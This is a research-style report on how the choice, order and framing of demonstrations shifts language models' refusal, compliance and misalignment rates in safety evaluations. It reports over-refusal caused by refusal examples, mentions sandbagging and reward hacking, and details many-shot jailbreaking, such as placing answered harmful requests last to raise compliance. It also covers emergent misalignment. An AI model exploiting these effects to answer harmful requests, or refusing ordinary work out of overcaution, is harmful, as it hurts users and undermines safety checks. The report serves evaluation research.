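# How the Choice of Demonstrations Changes Measured Safety Properties of Language Models

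## Demonstrations in safety evaluations and what can vary in them

A safety evaluation tests whether a language model can do, or tends to do, things that might cause harm, such as giving bomb-making instructions or cheating on a programming task. Many of these tests put *demonstrations*, which are example inputs paired with responses, before the question. A few demonstrations often change a model's behaviour even though its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) stay the same. Researchers call this change *in-context learning*. A test with no demonstrations is *zero-shot*, one with a handful is *few-shot*, and one with dozens to hundreds is *many-shot*. Developers can also fine-tune a model on demonstrations, which does change its weights. These are called *training demonstrations*, while those in the prompt are *in-context demonstrations*.

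The choice of demonstrations can change the score, sometimes by a point or two and sometimes by enough to reverse the conclusion.

### The parts of a few-shot prompt

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, give a prompt that is about as short as a few-shot prompt can be:

```
Input: Subpar acting. Sentiment: Negative
Input: Beautiful film. Sentiment: Positive
Input: Amazing. Sentiment:
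```

The top two lines are the *demonstration set*, which consists of these particular examples in this order. Each example pairs an input (the review excerpt) with a label (the answer). The words "Input:" and "Sentiment:" are part of the format, and the last line is the test question, with the answer left blank. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so the evaluator only needs to compare the probabilities of "Positive" and "Negative".

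In a test of a chat model, the same structure can be written as a conversation. Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, presented up to 128 demonstrations as earlier exchanges between a user and the assistant, then put a harmful request in the current turn. The "label" in such a test is the assistant's behaviour, either answering or refusing.

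### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A *capability evaluation* tests what a model can do when it gets help to do its best, while a *propensity evaluation* tests what it tends to do in given circumstances. Demonstrations play a different role in each, and failing to distinguish the two kinds of evaluation causes much confusion.

An evaluator testing whether a model can write a working exploit for a software flaw should supply whatever help brings out that ability, such as tools, clear instructions, worked examples, and perhaps some training. This help is called *elicitation*. If examples raise the score, the higher score is normally the better estimate, provided the examples do not give away the answers. A low zero-shot score may only mean that the model misread the answer format or was *sandbagging* (underperforming on purpose).

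No set of examples is "best" in that sense for a propensity test. A model might refuse 98% of harmful requests when nothing precedes them in the prompt, and 60% after sixty-four demonstrations of an assistant answering such requests. These rates describe the model's behavior in two different situations, so neither is a better estimate of a single underlying rate. Which one matters depends on the prompts the model will receive in use.

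Evaluators can also supply demonstrations unintentionally. A *scaffold* is the software, instructions and shared records around a model that let it work as an agent. It often gives the model a history of the model's earlier actions or a log of other agents' actions. The model receives these records as text, just as it receives the film reviews. A log entry with a task, an action and an accepted result has the parts of a demonstration, regardless of who wrote it or why. If the entry records an agent passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it (*reward hacking*), it demonstrates reward hacking. A test that includes forty steps of such history is therefore not zero-shot in any useful sense, even if it has no example section.

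### The score and its hidden arguments

Write *M* for the model, *D* for a set of *k* demonstrations and π(*D*) for those demonstrations in a particular order. Let *X* be the test questions and *b* the behaviour of interest, such as refusing or answering correctly. The measured score is the average, over the questions, of the probability of that behaviour:

$$S(M, \pi(D)) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} P(b \mid M, \pi(D), x)$$

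The notation follows *In-Context Example Ordering Guided by Label Distributions* (Xu, Cohen and colleagues, 2024), which averaged answer probabilities over a set of questions in this way. Safety evaluators more often sample answers and count them, often using an *automated judge*, a second language model that scores the answers and has label biases of its own. For harmful requests, they usually report the *compliance rate*, the share of requests that the model does not refuse.

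An evaluation that reports *S* without π(*D*) gives one value of a function without its input. Eight examples have 40,320 possible orders, as Xu and colleagues point out, and Dai and Patel's pool of 1,492 harmful demonstrations allows more than 10²⁵ ordered sets of eight. Each such sample is a *draw*, and most evaluations use very few draws. Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024), in *A Survey on Stability of Learning with Limited Labelled Data*, found 415 papers that address this kind of randomness, of which 254 recognised the problem without investigating it further. A later part of this report covers how to estimate a score across draws.

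Seven features of the examples can differ from one test to the next:

| What varies | In the film-review prompt | In a refusal test |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | which reviews appear | which requests appear, on which topics |
| Number | two, or sixteen | none, eight or 128 |
| Order | the negative review first or last | answered requests early or just before the test |
| Label balance | the share of positive labels | the share of requests answered rather than refused |
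| Correctness | whether the label fits the review | whether the reply is the one the developer's policy calls for |
| Format | "Input:" and "Sentiment:", or a question and answer | the opening phrase, length and layout of the replies |
| Role | lines inside one prompt | earlier turns, a quoted document, an agent's log |

The features of a demonstration set seldom vary one at a time. Drawing new demonstrations usually changes the label balance as well as the selection. With two labels, adding a fifth example to a balanced set of four always unbalances it.

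### Three findings from 2021 and 2022

The field rests on three studies of older models and plain classification tasks. None of them set out to study safety.

Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, in sizes from 2.7 to 175 billion parameters. For film reviews, they drew ten sets of four examples and ran the smallest version with every order of each set. Changing only the order could move accuracy from 54.3%, barely better than chance, to 93.4%. In one prompt with two examples, swapping them lowered accuracy from 88.5% to 51.3%.

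Zhao and colleagues traced much of this to two biases. *Majority-label bias* favours the answer that is most common among the examples. On a fact-recall task with four demonstrations, 50.2% of the model's answers repeated one of the four demonstrated answers, while a repeat was correct only 24.7% of the time. *Recency bias* favours the answers in the examples nearest the test question, and it can outweigh majority-label bias. After three positive reviews and then one negative, the model labelled nearly 90% of the test reviews negative, although half of them were positive. Zhao and colleagues also described a third bias, towards words that are common in the training text, which does not depend on the examples.

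Zhao and colleagues proposed *contextual calibration* to correct this bias. They kept the rest of the prompt, replaced the test input with a content-free string such as "N/A", and measured the probability the model gave each answer. An unbiased model would give each answer the same probability. With the two reviews above, GPT-3 gave 61.8% to "Positive". The correction divides each answer's probability by its probability for the content-free input. A review at 58% positive then scores 0.58/0.618 = 0.94 for "Positive" and 0.42/0.382 = 1.10 for "Negative", so the predicted label changes to "Negative". Calibration raised accuracy by up to 30 points. On a news-topic task with four examples, the largest GPT-3 went from 61.0% to 85.9%, and the standard deviation across example sets fell from 10.9 points to 1.3. The method can't be applied directly to most refusal tests because it requires access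 to the probabilities and a short list of possible answers. Zhao and colleagues left open-ended text to future work.

*Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (Lu, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) tests how the order of demonstrations affects accuracy. The study ran all 24 orders of four film-review examples with balanced labels through GPT-2 and GPT-3 models with 0.1 to 175 billion parameters. Some orders gave over 85% accuracy and others about 50%. An order that works well for one model may not work as well for another, so an evaluator cannot find one good order and reuse it on every model. One order gave 88.7% accuracy in the largest GPT-2 but 51.6% in the next size down, and the rankings of orders in the 2.7-billion-parameter and 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 models had a correlation of only 0.05.

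Larger models were less sensitive to the order of demonstrations, but the improvement varied by task. The largest GPT-3 averaged 93.9% on film reviews with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, but 71.2% with a deviation of 7.3 points on telling subjective sentences from objective ones. A model that looks stable on one task can therefore be unstable on another. Most of the bad orders had pushed predictions heavily towards one label, which fits Zhao and colleagues' diagnosis. Calibration raised accuracy, but the variation between orders remained high.

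*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) compared model performance with no demonstrations, with sixteen correctly labeled demonstrations, and with sixteen whose labels were picked at random. It tested six models on 26 datasets, though the two largest models ran on only six datasets. It used each model in two ways, scoring either the label given the input or the input given the label. Random labels lowered performance by only 0 to 5 points compared with correct labels, and the average drop was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

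Other features of the examples mattered more. Replacing the inputs with sentences from an unrelated source lowered performance by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the label. When the examples no longer paired inputs with labels, performance was about the same as with no examples, or worse. Min and colleagues concluded that the examples mostly convey the task's inputs, answers and layout, while the knowledge of which answer fits comes from pretraining.

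That conclusion described an average. Min and colleagues reported a loss of nearly 14 points for one model on a financial dataset, and a re-analysis in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) found that the insensitivity to labels did not hold in all the experimental settings. Random labels are also a mild intervention, since on a two-way task they are right half the time. Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, flipped every label instead. The accuracy of small models changed little. The larger text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model tuned to follow instructions, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, far below guessing, which means it was largely following the reversed labels. Model size did not fully explain the results, though. Google's PaLM fell as low as 31% with flipped labels, while its instruction-tuned version never dropped below chance.

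Since 2022, smaller models have become more sensitive to whether the labels in demonstrations are correct. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct eight demonstrations on each of eight tasks. Average accuracy was 69.5% with no demonstrations, 79.3% with correct labels and 52.8% with flipped labels. On one film-review dataset, flipping the labels reduced accuracy from 92.5% to 47.4%. This is near chance, so the model stopped classifying reviews correctly but did not learn the reversed rule. The 2022 conclusion that labels hardly matter is therefore a poor guide for safety evaluators.

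### What has held up in newer models

Order still matters, but its typical effect looks smaller. *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten sets of examples in ten orders each, on open models of up to 27 billion parameters and on GPT-5-nano, a small commercial model. Changing the order moved accuracy by a standard deviation of 1.97 points, compared with 2.25 for changing the examples. If accuracy across orders is normally distributed, the best and worst of ten orders would be about six points apart, which is enough to swap two models in a ranking.

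The number of demonstrations changes how much their order matters. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026), on tasks that needed no reasoning, accuracy varied less across five random orders of the same set as the set grew. On reasoning tasks, where the demonstrations spelled out intermediate steps, it varied more. Order can also affect the result on a single prompt even when the effect averages out over many prompts. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that shuffling twelve demonstrations left the mean result unchanged, although the attention mechanism that reads them weighted the last slot roughly 1.6 to 2.3 times as heavily as the first, because other components cancelled out the difference.

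Dai and Patel found recency bias in refusal as well. When the demonstrations were 32 harmless and 32 harmful requests, all answered, putting the harmful ones last instead of first raised compliance by 35 percentage points in Gemma-4-31B, 19 in Llama-3.1-8B and 13 in OLMo-3.1-32B. The order made almost no difference in GPT-OSS-20B.

*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) studied an extreme form of the majority-label effect in six base models (models without instruction tuning) of up to 8 billion parameters. Accuracy was between 51% and 86% with balanced labels, but fell to 12% or less when all eight demonstrations carried the same wrong label. Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 42% when seven of the eight demonstrations had the wrong label and 0% when all eight did. One corrective example raised accuracy from 0% to 100% when it was placed last, but had no effect when it was placed first. Contextual calibration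 still left a 40-point gap in accuracy. The effect is probably smaller in chat models, since the normal conversation format reduced the gap to 18 points in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

Reasoning and scale both seem to reduce position bias. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures the gap between the best and worst position when the correct option of multiple-choice questions is moved from (A) through (D). This gap concerns where the correct answer appears, not the order of the demonstrations, but demonstrations still affected it. Five demonstrations with bare answers widened the gap from 1.6 to 10.1 points in DeepSeek-V3.2, but narrowed it slightly in GPT-5.2 (3.6 to 2.2) and DeepSeek-V4 (8.1 to 7.2). When the five demonstrations included written-out reasoning, the gap was 1.0 in DeepSeek-V3.2 but rose to 8.1 in GPT-5.2, so reasoning does not always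 reduce the bias.

Examples also help less when the model has built-in reasoning. In *Assessing Readability with LLMs* (2026), where models ranked texts by difficulty, the first example per class raised the rank correlation by 0.080 for models that scored directly and by 0.016 for models with built-in reasoning. With more examples, the average correlation stopped rising, though accuracy on individual texts kept improving.

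### Examples as evidence and examples as a shift

There are two common ways to explain why a prompt changes behaviour when the weights stay the same.

On one account, demonstrations are evidence about what kind of text the model is continuing. Pretraining leaves a model able to continue text from many tasks and many kinds of speaker, or *personas*, and each demonstration makes some of these more probable and others less. For example, if the assistant in a transcript has answered every criminal request so far, it will probably answer the next. Dai and Patel trace the idea to Xie and colleagues, who treated in-context learning as Bayesian inference about a hidden concept that runs through the prompt, and to Bigelow and colleagues, who described examples as accumulating evidence about such concepts. The account fits Min and colleagues' result well. If the examples only have to identify the task,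 then the inputs, the answer words and the layout may identify it even when the labels are wrong.

The Bayesian account explains recency bias less well. In its simplest version, each example multiplies the odds by some factor, so the order of the examples should not matter. Explaining the bias requires a further assumption, such as that recent text is a better guide to what comes next. Liu raises a stronger objection. When the demonstrated labels were a mix of nonsense words, the models gave the sensible answer less than 0.2% probability, although Liu argues that such labels should not be evidence for any coherent task. This point seems weaker than Liu suggests, since "answer with one of these odd words" is itself a task that the examples support. In Llama-3.2-1B, when the examples had the same wrong label, the correct answer could still be read from the middle layers, but later layers overwrote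 it. This overwriting is a bigger problem for the Bayesian account as a description of the model's internal computation than as a description of its output.

The other account, which explains less about causes, is that the examples *shift answer probabilities* towards some answers regardless of the question. Zhao and colleagues found that the biases they identified mostly took this form. For one film-review prompt, raising the cut-off for "Positive" from 50% to 68% was enough to reach 94% accuracy. The model could tell good reviews from bad, but the prompt had made it assign too much probability to "Positive".

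The natural unit for such a shift is the log-odds, ln(*p*/(1−*p*)), which is zero at 50% and grows without limit as *p* approaches 100%. Dai and Patel modelled compliance this way:

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \ln(N_h+1) + \beta_2 \ln(N_b+1)$$

Here *P* is the probability that the model complies, *N*ₕ and *N*_b are the numbers of answered harmful and harmless requests, and the coefficients β give the direction and strength of each influence. Because of the logarithms, the tenth example adds less than the second.

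The two accounts are closer than their wording suggests, because evidence multiplies the odds, which is the same as adding a shift to the log-odds. They differ on whether that shift is the same for every question. If it were, an empty input would reveal it and calibration would remove it. The variation that Lu, Bartolo and colleagues still found after calibration, and the 40 points in Liu's experiments, suggest that much of the effect depends on how the examples relate to the particular question.

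Even a uniform shift has uneven results. Take examples that move the log-odds of refusal by 1:

| Refusal rate before | After a shift of +1 | After a shift of −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73% | 27% |
| 95% | 98% | 87% |
| 99% | 99.6% | 97% |

The same demonstrations can add 23 percentage points to the refusal rate on a request the model refuses about half the time, but only 3 points on one it already refuses almost every time. Because the effect depends on the refusal rate for each request, an average across requests can mislead. Suppose two models both refuse 50% of the time on average. The first has a 50% chance of refusing each request, while the second refuses half the requests 99% of the time and the other half 1% of the time. A shift of +1 in the log-odds of refusal on every request raises the first model's average to 73% and the second's to only 51%. An evaluator who wants to know how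 fragile a score is therefore needs the refusal rate for each request.

Percentage points can also understate harm. If a model's refusal rate on harmful requests falls from 95% to 87%, the drop is only 8 points, but the model answers about two and a half times as many of those requests as before.

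## Refusal rates after mixed examples of answered requests

Chat models that normally refuse harmful requests become more likely to answer them when the prompt contains many examples of an assistant answering such requests. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) confirmed in Llama-3.1-8B that compliance grows predictably with the number of examples. Further training removed most of the effect and also reduced refusals of harmless requests.

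A prompt whose examples are all answered harmful requests shows an assistant that answers every request and also one that answers harmful requests in particular. If refusals fall, an evaluator can't tell which pattern caused the drop. Dai and Patel separated the two patterns by mixing answered harmful requests with answered harmless ones.

### Three hypotheses about what the examples convey

Dai and Patel tested Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3.1-32B, Gemma-4-31B and GPT-OSS-20B on 1,404 harmful queries from three public benchmarks. They ran each query with two random draws of demonstrations. WildGuard, a language model trained to classify safety-related text, labelled each reply as a refusal or not. With no demonstrations in the prompt, Llama complied with 33.8% of the queries, Gemma with 22.4%, OLMo with 15.7% and GPT-OSS with 10.3%.

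They compared three hypotheses about how compliance depends on the number of harmful examples, *N*ₕ, and harmless examples, *N*_b:

- **Total count.** Only the sum *N*ₕ + *N*_b matters. The examples convey that the assistant answers requests, and the content of the requests is irrelevant.
- **Harmful count.** Only *N*ₕ matters. A chat model already answers harmless requests, so more examples of this add no information.
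- **Joint count.** Both numbers matter. Harmless examples might make harmful compliance more likely (*amplification*) or less likely (*dilution*).

To test the total-count hypothesis, Dai and Patel fixed the total at 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 examples and varied the harmful share from 0% to 100% in steps of 25 points. If only the total mattered, compliance would not change with the harmful share. A chi-squared test gives the probability of seeing differences at least as large as those observed if the five underlying rates were equal. Because they tested six totals per model, they required a probability below 0.0083 (0.05 divided by six).

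The total-count prediction failed for Llama, Gemma and OLMo at every total, and their compliance generally rose with the harmful share. Dai and Patel repeated the test with harmless rewrites of the harmful requests, which kept roughly the same sentence structure and length. The differences in compliance were again significant at every total in all three models, so they were not due to the harmless examples being shorter or on unrelated topics.

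The results for GPT-OSS-20B are less clear. With ordinary chat questions as the harmless examples, its compliance differed significantly at four of the six totals. With harmless questions that look risky, it differed significantly only at 64 and 128 examples, and with the rewrites it never did. Dai and Patel conclude that all four models distinguish harmful from harmless examples, but the comparison using the rewrites, which are the best match, doesn't support this for GPT-OSS. Its compliance barely changed under any mixture, so there was little change for the hypotheses to explain.

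### How much harmless examples change compliance

The harmful-count and joint-count hypotheses make different predictions when the number of harmful examples stays fixed. Dai and Patel held that number at 8, 16 or 32, added harmless examples, and fitted the log-odds equation given in the previous section. Its coefficient β₂ measures the influence of harmless examples. A value of zero supports the harmful-count hypothesis, a negative value means dilution, and a positive value means amplification.

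Because the equation uses ln(*N*_b + 1), going from no harmless examples to 32 adds β₂ ln 33 to the log-odds. This multiplies the odds of compliance by

$$e^{\beta_2 \ln 33} = 33^{\beta_2}$$

For Gemma, 33 to the power −0.2010 is 0.50, so 32 harmless examples halve the odds that it answers a harmful request.

| Model | β₂ | Odds multiplied by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.2010 | 0.50 | Dilution |
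| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.1782 | 0.54 | Dilution |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | −0.0118 | 0.96 | No significant effect |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.0319 | 1.12 | Slight amplification |

Halving the odds lowers a compliance rate of 40% to 25%, and a rate of 5% to about 2.6%. Most of the reduction comes early. In the fitted equation, the first eight harmless examples cut Gemma's odds by 36%, and increasing the number from 32 to 64 cuts them by only a further 13%.

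The amplification in GPT-OSS is too small to matter in most evaluations, since a factor of 1.12 would raise its compliance from 10.3% to about 11.4%. The p-value of 0.011 also overstates the evidence, because the regression treats about 42,000 replies as independent although they come from the same 1,404 queries. The OLMo result is not significant, but its coefficient and p-value imply a 95% interval of roughly 0.91 to 1.01 for the factor, so any dilution is slight if the regression's assumptions are about right.

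Dilution has two plausible explanations. Dai and Patel suggest that harmless exchanges strengthen the persona of a helpful and harmless assistant, which fits the account of demonstrations as evidence. A simpler explanation is crowding, in which each harmful example has less influence because the prompt contains more examples.

Crowding alone can't explain Llama's results. It could at most cancel the effect of the harmful examples and return compliance to the rate with no examples. But when 16 of 64 examples were harmful, Llama's compliance was 10.5 percentage points below that rate, even with the harmful examples placed last. The harmless exchanges must therefore have lowered compliance themselves. An evaluator could include 16 answered harmful requests among 64 examples and still get a safer-looking score than with no examples.

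### Where the harmful examples appear

These regressions used prompts with all the harmless examples before the harmful ones. Dai and Patel also tried five arrangements of 64 examples: harmful first, harmful last, harmful in the middle, alternating, and random.

With 32 examples of each kind, Gemma, Llama and OLMo showed the recency bias described in the previous section. Their compliance was 13 to 35 points higher when the harmful examples came last than when they came first. Alternating and random orders gave similar results to each other, between those two. The orders ranked broadly the same in all three susceptible models, whereas Lu, Bartolo and colleagues had found that good orders for classification did not carry over between models.

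Placing the harmful examples in the middle gave nearly the same compliance as placing them first. In the middle arrangement, 16 harmless exchanges separated the last harmful example from the test question, compared with 32 when the harmful examples came first. Sixteen exchanges were apparently enough to remove most of the recency effect.

The order of the examples can determine whether an evaluator who tests only one order finds that they weaken or strengthen refusal. With the even mixture and the harmful examples last, Llama's compliance was 7 points above its rate with no examples. Moving the harmful examples to the front lowered compliance by about 19 points, which would put it roughly 12 points below the rate with no examples.

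The effect also depends on the mixture. With 16 harmful and 48 harmless examples, Gemma complied with 51.1% of harmful requests when the harmful examples came last, and with 22% to 32% in the other orders. The low end of that range is about the same as its 22.4% compliance rate with no examples. The regression therefore measured dilution in the order that usually produces the most compliance, and it probably understates the effect of harmless examples that come later.

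With 48 harmful and 16 harmless examples, Gemma complied slightly more often when the two kinds alternated (72.5%) than when the harmful ones came last (68.3%). This is not clear evidence against recency bias, because the harmless examples in the alternating order ran out halfway through and the last 32 examples were all harmful. How much an "alternating" prompt actually alternates therefore depends on the mixture.

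A small difference in Llama's results fits recency bias less well. With 16 harmful examples, its compliance was 19.7% when they came first, 16.7% in alternating order and 15.8% in random order. Dai and Patel describe the ordering work as exploratory and report no significance tests for it. Gemma's 35-point gap is far too large to be sampling noise in thousands of replies, but I would not build a theory on Llama's difference of 3 or 4 points.

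### How training changes the effect of harmless examples

Harmless examples had almost no effect on the finished OLMo model, but they had a larger effect earlier in its training. OLMo's developers release intermediate versions, so Dai and Patel could repeat the experiment at three stages. The earliest version had gone through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The next had also gone through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of answers with one marked as better. The finished model had then been trained with reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

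After supervised fine-tuning, β₂ was +0.0919, so 32 examples of an assistant answering harmless questions multiplied the odds of harmful compliance by about 1.38. After DPO, β₂ was −0.0114, and it stayed almost the same in the finished model, although reinforcement learning lowered compliance overall.

Dai and Patel's experiment supports the claim that the change appeared between two versions of one model. This is narrower than the claim in their abstract that preference optimisation is the critical stage. The DPO stage introduced both new training data and a new training method, and either could have caused the change. The study includes no comparable intermediate versions of Llama and Gemma, which showed dilution, so it is unclear whether harmless examples had the opposite effect on those models earlier in training.

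### Copying a format without complying

A model can copy the layout of the example answers and still refuse the request. Dai and Patel tested this by giving every example answer the same opening, either a neutral label or an agreeable phrase. They then measured how often replies to harmful requests began with that opening.

Llama used the neutral label in 86% to 92% of its replies regardless of the mixture of examples. Over the same mixtures, its compliance rate ranged from 10.5 points below to 17 points above its rate with no examples. In the even mixture, 86.9% of its refusals included the label. Gemma, by contrast, copied the agreeable phrase in 52.1% of its compliant replies but in only 0.1% of its refusals.

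Dai and Patel infer that refusal in Gemma overrides the demonstrated format, while Llama handles format and compliance separately. The percentages fit this explanation, but they don't establish whether compliance leads to the agreeable opening or the opening leads to compliance. Models write from left to right, so an agreeable opening could make compliance more likely. Adding the agreeable phrase to the examples did raise compliance by 9 to 16 points in Llama and OLMo, but in Gemma it lowered compliance by 19 to 23 points, which nobody has yet explained.

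The classifier is another possible source of these differences. A refusal that opens agreeably may be harder for WildGuard to recognise, and Dai and Patel used no other measure of compliance. They also counted every reply that was not a refusal as compliance, even if it was vague or useless. They cut each example to 2,000 characters, so many of the longer answers would have ended abruptly, and complete answers might have a different effect.

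### Harmless exchanges in agents and production models

Dai and Patel studied only open models with at most 32 billion parameters. Two other studies suggest that harmless exchanges affect refusal in a wider range of models, including commercial ones.

In *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, Sun, Liu and Weng (2026) gave seven open models tools such as simulated email and bank accounts. Each agent completed between zero and twenty ordinary tasks before receiving one of 400 harmful ones. Llama-3.1-8B acted safely on 5.7% of the harmful tasks when they came first, 38.8% after one ordinary task, and 57.8% after twenty. All seven models improved, though Gemma-4-26B, which had less room to improve, rose only from 82.9% to 91.8%.

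To find the cause, Sun and colleagues replaced parts of the history. In Llama-3.3-70B, twenty real exchanges raised the safety rate from 24% to 62%. When they kept the agent's answers but replaced the users' requests with random text, the rate rose by only 2 points. When they kept the requests but replaced the answers with short agreeable sentences, the rate rose to 86%. In this model, the requests therefore seem to matter more than the answers.

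That last figure overstates the gain in safety, because agreeable sentences without any tool use also taught the agents to stop using their tools. An agent that makes fewer tool calls has fewer chances to do harm, even if its judgement is no better. On a separate test of ordinary tool use, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 78% to 50%. Real exchanges did not have this effect, since accuracy on two tool-use tests changed by between −4 and +8 points across the seven models.

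*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) found a related effect in nine production models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The test questions asked for a negative opinion about a class of real institutions, for example by asking which one best fits a given criticism. Putting one harmless factual question and its answer before the test question lowered compliance in all nine models, by an average of 17.8 percentage points. GPT-5 mini's compliance fell from 46.0% to 11.5%.

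These opinion questions are contentious but not clearly harmful, so the drop is hard to count as a safety gain. Harmless exchanges may make models more cautious about borderline requests in general. A factual question may also prime the model for more factual questions, making it less likely to give an opinion. Either way, a test with only harmful requests would miss this drawback.

### Examples of refusal

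Demonstrations of refusal often make a model safer, but they can also increase *over-refusal*, the refusal of harmless requests.

Sun and colleagues tested this by filling an agent's history with harmful requests and short refusals. With twenty examples, refusals of legitimate tasks rose from 0% to 14.8% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.6% to 12.8% in Llama-3.3-70B, but only from 0% to 0.8% in Qwen3-30B. The examples generally improved safety more than ordinary tasks did, but they made the agents worse at using tools and sometimes caused large drops in safety.

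The benefit is less reliable in ordinary chat. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, tested safe examples as a defence in six open models. With the examples, three models accepted fewer unsafe requests and the other three accepted more. Mistral-7B accepted 35% of unsafe requests, up from 28%, and fully refused 2.4% of harmless but risky-sounding questions, up from 0.4%. There were at most 250 questions of each kind, so differences this small may be partly noise. Still, most of the models refused slightly more harmless requests when given the examples.

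The wording of the refusals affects how much over-refusal they cause. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, gave base models five demonstrations, three of which responded to harmful requests. These three responses contained a stock refusal such as "I can't help with that", an explanation of why the request was harmful, or both. The table shows how often each model then answered harmless questions that contained risky-sounding words:

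| Model | Stock refusal only | Explanation only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61% | 83% | 59% |
| Mistral-7B | 52% | 70% | 47% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56% | 76% | 60% |

After examples with a stock refusal, a model refused to explain how to "kill" a Python process, which means stopping a program. Compliance with harmful requests stayed between 0% and 7% in every condition. Explanations alone were slightly less protective on one of the two harmful test sets, where Llama complied with 6% of requests, compared with 1% after stock refusals alone.

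Kim and Kim did not test a prompt without refusal examples, so the table can't show how much over-refusal the examples added in total. *RIDE* (Hua, Qu et al., 2025) compares prompts with and without examples, using an automated judge's scores. Adding one example that refused a harmful request and then offered advice raised untuned models' safety scores by an average of 2.19 points and their helpfulness scores by 0.51. Ordinary examples in the best style raised helpfulness by 1.69 but safety by only 0.14. Even a refusal example can therefore make an untuned model's answers more helpful, probably because it also demonstrates how an assistant writes. This means that over-refusal can go unnoticed when average helpfulness rises.

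Stock refusals and explanations differ in the same way when used as training demonstrations, and the difference grows with the number of demonstrations. When Kim and Kim fine-tuned Llama on stock refusals, increasing the safety examples from 256 to 2,048 reduced the share of harmless questions the model answered from 46% to 18%. With explanations alone, the share stayed at about 65%.

Repetition seems to be part of the problem, even when the repeated words have nothing to do with refusal. Starting every explanation with "Thank you for asking!" reduced the share of harmless questions that Llama answered from 65% to 45%, but reduced Qwen2.5-7B's share only from 71% to 65%. A fixed opening may help a model associate risky-sounding words with one type of response. Written rules can also cause over-refusal. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment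 via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*, found that a one-sentence safety reminder raised Qwen3-8B's over-refusal rate from 5.1% to 12.7%.

In production models, the effect of an earlier refusal varies by model family. Jordan had each model refuse an extreme version of an opinion question and then asked for the milder version. Compared with asking the milder question directly, compliance rose from 29.3% to 65.8% in Claude Opus 5, but fell from 58.8% to 43.3% in GPT-5.6 Sol and from 24.7% to 1.7% in Gemini 3.1 Pro. The user also makes a concession by asking for the milder version, so this test does not isolate the effect of the refusal. In all nine models, compliance was lower when the refused request was on an unrelated topic than when it was on a related one.

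The measured effect of the related refusal depends on the baseline as well as the model. The refusal significantly lowered compliance in three of the nine models compared with an empty prompt, but compliance was higher in all nine after the refusal than after one harmless question and answer. An evaluator who wants to measure the effect of a refusal example therefore needs both comparisons, because an empty prompt lacks both the refusal and any earlier conversation.

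## Harmful advice presented as an example or as a document

Examples of bad behaviour can also change how a model answers harmless questions on unrelated topics. Researchers call this effect *emergent misalignment* and first saw it after fine-tuning. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice after being trained to write insecure code. Afonin and colleagues later produced the effect without fine-tuning, by putting examples in the prompt.

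Earlier prompts of this kind contained harmful answers and laid them out as a series of prompts and responses, with an empty response at the end for the model to fill. Either feature could explain the result. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* by keeping the answers fixed and changing how the prompt presented them.

### The same eight answers in two framings

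The harmful answers in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) came from two public datasets, one of risky financial advice and one of reckless sports advice. In a sample from the first, a parent asks about a savings account for a child's education, and the assistant recommends cryptocurrencies instead. In one from the second, a first-time skydiver asks about training, and the assistant suggests skipping most of it.

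In the demonstration framing, the prompt showed eight user questions with their harmful answers, followed by the test question and an empty response. In the document framing, the prompt presented the same eight answers, word for word and in the same order, as excerpts to consult, without the users' questions. The model answered 64 test questions, including how to make money quickly and what it would wish for.

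An automated judge, Claude Opus 4.8, scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. The *broad misalignment rate* is

$$\frac{\text{answers with coherence} \geq 50 \text{ and alignment} < 30}{\text{all answers}}$$

The coherence threshold keeps gibberish from counting as misalignment. Incoherent answers stay in the denominator, so they lower the measured misalignment rate. This affects the document framing more, because the judge rejected far more answers as incoherent there (20 of 128 in one finance run, compared with 3 of 128 in the example framing).

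Both thresholds are conventions from the first study of emergent misalignment. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) rescored the same answers using different judges and different rules for scores exactly on a threshold, and the rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. A single rate can also hide which kinds of harm increased. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measured eight behaviours separately and found that fine-tuned models with similar broad rates could differ widely in which behaviours had changed.

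Framing changed Gemini 3.1 Pro's misalignment rate by much more than that measurement range. After finance advice, 30.6% of its answers were misaligned when the advice was framed as a demonstration and 0.6% when it was framed as a document. After sports advice, the rates were 32.3% and 0.8%. The differences are 30.0 and 31.6 percentage points, with 95% intervals of about 20 to 41 and 22 to 42.

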